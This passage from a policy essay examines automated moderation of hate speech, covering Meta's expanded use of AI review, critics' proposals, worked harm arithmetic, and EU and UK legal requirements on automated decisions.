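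In 2020 EFF asked platforms to make their pandemic-era automation temporary. Checkstep's *Who Watches the Automated Watchmen* compares this to asking someone who has just switched to GPS to go back to a paper map. Checkstep sells moderation software, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but it is probably right that no large platform will go back.

Meta's case is weaker for hate speech and extremism, because none of the results it gave in March covered them. The new systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Software can often check for evidence of a scam, such as a web address that imitates a shop's, but whether a post is hateful depends on its target and often on the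 writer's purpose.

The volume argument is also weaker for hate than for content in general. Facebook removed 5.8 million posts for hate in the last quarter of 2024, before it cut back its automatic searches. If reviewers had read ten flagged posts for each one removed, at a minute a post, the work would have taken about 970,000 hours, or roughly 2,000 full-time reviewers for the quarter. Reading a billion removals of every kind once each at the same speed would take about 35,000 reviewers. A company of Meta's size could afford 2,000 reviewers for hate, although it would need them in dozens of languages and at all hours.

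A classifier also misjudges the same kind of post everywhere until somebody corrects it, whereas human reviewers misjudge different posts. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025.

The co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board see promise in Meta's latest approach to content moderation but think it lacks openness. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues write in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They want Meta to publish its test results and accept independent oversight, whether people or software make the decisions. The Oversight Board (2024) had already urged platforms to build protections for free expression into these tools early, because a system is very hard to overhaul once it runs at massive scale.

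### Automating only clear and severe cases

Meta took a narrower position in January 2025, and formally still holds it for posts that its software searches for without a user's report. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the company's filters used to scan for any violation but would now look for illegal and severe ones, and that Meta would act on the rest only after a user reported them. He said Meta would also require "much higher confidence" before its filters took a post down. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that scanning for everything had led to too many mistakes and too much censorship.

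FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, welcomed the change. EFF said that reducing automatic flagging and adding staff for appeals were positive measures "in theory", but condemned the new rules that let users post more anti-LGBTQ speech.

One weakness of this position is that it treats severe violations as clear ones. Terrorism is on Meta's list of severe violations, but Facebook's terrorism filters have misclassified news reports and criticism as support. A post that praises a mass murder in a forum's private slang is severe but unclear, whereas a crude racial slur aimed at a stranger may not count as severe even though it is clear. A rule based on severity therefore gives software some of the cases it classifies least accurately.

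If platforms wait for reports, they miss hateful posts that no reader objects to. If each reader has a 1% chance of reporting a post, the chance of at least one report is 87% with 200 readers and 18% with 20. In a closed group whose members mostly agree with the writer, the chance per reader might be 0.01%, which would give a post with 200 readers only a 2% chance of being reported. Users also make false reports. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* warns that coordinated groups can use reports as a weapon and that the most active reporters may represent a narrow group.

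*More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, estimated that Meta's change could end enforcement in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying. The estimate was based on an interpretation of Meta's announcement, and Meta still acts on reports in those areas, so the real effect must be smaller.

### Software that sorts, people who decide

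EFF took the opposite view in 2026, arguing that software should flag and rank posts while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. It wants users to be able to add context when they appeal, and human moderators to decide the appeals promptly. It also wants regular audits for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data, and asks lawmakers not to mandate automation.

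Wang, Koneru and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because so many platform rules depend on intent. They would combine automatic detection with user reports and community feedback, and train the software on moderators' corrections.

EFF's recommendation is stricter than the standard it cites, the Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups wrote for platforms. The principles allow a company to remove content automatically, even without human review, if it has "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. A supporter of narrow automation could accept that rule, so some of the disagreement is about whether any hate speech classifier is good enough to justify that confidence.

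Human reviewers make mistakes too, and a reviewer who knows that software has flagged a post may just agree with the software. This matters a great deal on the hypothetical platform from earlier, where the classifier flags 139,890 posts a day as hateful, 80,000 of them correctly, and misses another 20,000 hateful posts. A wrongful removal counts as 4 units of harm, and a hateful post left up counts as 1.

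| What happens to flagged posts | Hateful posts removed | Other posts removed | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software removes them all | 80,000 | 59,890 | 259,560 |
| Reviewers are right 90% of the time | 72,000 | 5,989 | 51,956 |
| Reviewers are right on 90% of hateful posts but 70% of others | 72,000 | 17,967 | 99,868 |
| Nobody removes anything | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

Reviewers who are right 90% of the time cut the harm by four fifths, while those who tend to agree with the classifier do about as well as no moderation. Human review helps only if reviewers have the time, language skills and access to the thread that they need to overrule the classifier.

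### What platforms do now

Meta's own figures are the best public record of what happened after it narrowed its automatic searches.

| Period | What Meta reported |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | Mistakes in the US down by half since the January announcement |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Mistakes in the US down by more than 75% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | More than 90% of removals correct on Facebook, more than 87% on Instagram |
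| Second quarter of 2026 | About 91% correct on Facebook, about 92% on Instagram |

The first two rows come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). A company that removes three quarters fewer posts will make three quarters fewer mistakes even if its accuracy stays the same, and Facebook's removals for hate fell by 79% between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Meta first published its precision for that third quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much accuracy improved in the months after January. The rise in precision on Instagram since then looks like a real improvement.

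SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, doubts that the figures reflect what users see, because Meta loosened its hate-speech rules at the same time.

Other evidence suggests that Meta's reduced moderation did some harm. Engadget reports that bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta blamed on a spike in March. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) describes a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found a surge of threats and hate against American elected officials after the change. American politics also became more violent in that period, so we can't tell from the report how much of the rise came from weaker moderation.

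While Meta narrowed what its software searches for, it gave language models more of the remaining review work. At first, in 2025, the models only took posts out of the review queue when Meta was sure the posts broke no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. That is a sensible start if a wrongful removal is worse than a missed post, because a model that only clears posts can't remove anything wrongly.

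Meta then planned to hand much more of its moderation to AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools will take over work from people at firms such as Accenture. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that Meta put AI's share of content review at 50% in June. The 90% in that title seems to be a share of the work, not the staff. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says AI should handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026.

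The 13% reduction in errors that Meta reports for these models is modest. If reviewers get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, the models would get 8.7 wrong, and they could be no better than reviewers in a category such as hate speech with little effect on the average. heise online also reports that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so they may have learned the reviewers' habits along with the rules. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* quotes an insider who says that the models still remove or hide harmless posts, and that Meta has too little oversight for such a fast change. Meta rejects the criticism.

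Meta credits language models with lowering the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. It has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence, which is especially worrying for hate speech. If similar models enforce the rules and label the sample used to measure prevalence, they may miss the same coded hate both times, and the published figure would be too low. Meta could check for this by having people label part of each sample without seeing the model's answer.

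Other platforms automate at least as much. TikTok removed about 189 million videos in the second quarter of 2025, according to its enforcement report. Automation removed about 164 million of them. TikTok later restored about 7.5 million, or 4% of all the videos removed. X says in its reports under EU law that it uses both machine-learning models and hand-written rules, and that software acts alone in some cases where a model has a good record.

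YouTube tried wider automation in spring 2020, when the pandemic kept its reviewers at home. It removed about 11 million videos in three months, nearly twice as many as in the previous three. Users appealed against about 325,000 of those removals and YouTube reversed about half, compared with about a quarter of appeals in the earlier period. It then returned more of the decisions to people. Those classifiers are now old, and the videos covered every kind of violation, but few experiments at this scale have become public.

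Appeal figures like these can't be compared with Meta's precision. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and one in five of the wronged users appeals successfully. The platform restores 20 posts, or 2% of removals, although 10% of removals were wrong. The restoration rate can be low because the software is accurate, or because users don't know they can appeal or don't expect it to help.

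### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act sets detailed limits on automated moderation. A platform that removes a post, reduces its reach or suspends its author must give reasons and state whether software detected the post or made the decision. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on those complaints, and the platform may not rely on software alone. A user who loses can go to a certified outside body, though its decision does not bind the platform.

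Meta promises users outside the EU that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, whereas the EU rule also covers the removal of a single post.

The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of their software's accuracy and its possible rate of error. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. Arabic and Turkish are not official EU languages, so a platform can comply without reporting how its software performs in two languages that millions of people in Europe speak.

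Other parts of the Act encourage platforms to automate moderation. A platform can become liable for an illegal post if it knows about the post and doesn't act quickly, although the Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor posts. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risk that their services spread illegal content, and software is the cheapest way to show that they are trying to do so.

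A 2026 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice could add to this pressure. The case concerned a service that relayed users' alerts about roadside checks, and the court took a broad view of when a company controls what its users post. EFF's *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026) warns that courts might apply the same reasoning to any platform that ranks posts. A platform that lost its legal protection this way could be liable for posts that nobody had reported, which would give it a strong incentive to filter everything.

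The EU's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, sets the tightest deadline. Platforms must remove a terrorist post within one hour of an order from a national authority. Fines for persistent failure can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. Because an official has already judged the post, a platform needs somebody on duty at all hours but doesn't need a classifier. The pressure to automate comes later, because authorities can require platforms that have received repeated orders to take steps against further terrorist content.

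Under the regulation, these steps need not include automated tools. If a platform uses them, it must have safeguards, particularly human checks, against removing material that isn't terrorist content. Journalism, research, art and posts that argue against terrorism don't count as terrorist content. Platforms must also keep what they remove for six months, which slightly reduces the loss of evidence.

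Since March 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to run proportionate systems that minimise how long the most serious illegal content stays up, including terrorism and stirring up racial hatred. Platforms must also have particular regard to users' freedom of expression. To treat a post as illegal, a platform needs reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the writer's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to think that a defence would succeed. A classifier reading a single post doesn't have the facts to make these judgements.

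Ofcom, the regulator, has mostly recommended automation for the simpler job of recognising known material. Its first codes ask certain services to use hash matching, which compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. In June 2025 it proposed the same for terrorist material. Hash matching can recognise another copy of the Christchurch video without interpreting any words, but it can't tell a copy that glorifies the killer from one in a news report. The Act requires Ofcom to consider accuracy, effectiveness and freedom from bias before it recommends software that looks for violations by itself.

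### Matching the penalty to the certainty

Removal is only one of the things a platform can do with a doubtful post. It can also attach a warning label or show the post to fewer people. The arithmetic from earlier extends easily to these options. Let p be the probability that a post is hateful, and keep the costs of 1 for leaving up a hateful post and 4 for removing another post. Suppose that a label prevents 30% of a hateful post's harm and costs 0.1 when it is wrong, and that reduced reach prevents 80% and costs 1 when it is wrong. The expected harm of each option is then:

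- leave the post alone: p
- label: 0.1(1 − p) + 0.7p
- reduce reach: (1 − p) + 0.2p
- remove: 4(1 − p)

| Probability that the post is hateful | Leave | Label | Reduce reach | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | **0.20** | 0.22 | 0.84 | 3.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.40** | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 | **0.36** | 0.80 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.22 | **0.12** |

The best choice is to leave the post alone below a probability of 0.25, label it from 0.25, reduce its reach from 0.64 and remove it from 0.94. When removal and inaction were the only choices, removal became worthwhile at 0.8. The milder options raise the probability needed for removal because they let a platform act on a doubtful post without removing it. The exact cut-offs depend on invented figures for the harm of each outcome, and on scores that match real frequencies.

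Human review would still do better over most of this range if each review counts as a loss of 0.1 and reviewers are always right. Labels and reduced reach are therefore most useful while a post waits for a reviewer, or when there are more doubtful posts than reviewers can read. A platform could also wait for a person to confirm a violation before adding a strike to the account, since strikes turn small differences in error rates into large differences in suspensions.

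Since 2023, X has limited the visibility of some posts that may break its rule on hateful conduct, and put a public label on them that says so. When a platform reduces a post's reach without telling the author, the author may never find out and so can't appeal. In principle, EU law solves this by requiring platforms to give authors reasons for demoting posts as well as for removing them.

A platform can also require stronger evidence before imposing its harshest penalty. In March 2026 Meta said it would remove content about QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, when it appears with signs of a threat. This fits the finding that talk of violence and logistics, not ideology, separated extremists who acted from those who didn't.

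Platforms can take some measures before making any decision about a post. Wang, Koneru and colleagues cite earlier studies in which prompts shown to people as they write, warning screens and limits on forwarding reduced offensive language or the spread of misinformation. A prompt triggered by mistake delays the writer by a few seconds, so a platform can use a much lower score threshold for prompts than for deleting posts. These measures slow down everyone who sees them, so a business that depends on user activity may resist them.

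### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement would narrow if platforms measured four things.

- **How well language models judge hate speech.** Supporters of wide automation assume that the gains on scams and impersonation carry over. Meta could publish precision and recall for hateful conduct alone, by language, for its models and its reviewers on the same posts.
- **How much hate nobody reports.** Narrow automation is safe only if users report most of what matters. Staff could label random posts from places where few people report anything, including closed groups.
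- **Whether reviewers think for themselves.** A platform could mix unflagged posts into the queue and hide the classifier's verdict from half of its reviewers. If both halves made the same decisions, that would support the people who want humans to decide.
- **How many wrongful removals survive an appeal.** Independent reviewers could recheck a random sample of removals, including those that nobody contested.

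Platforms hold nearly all of the data for these tests. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms for studies of risks in the EU. The Oversight Board's co-chairs have also offered to assess Meta's new systems independently.
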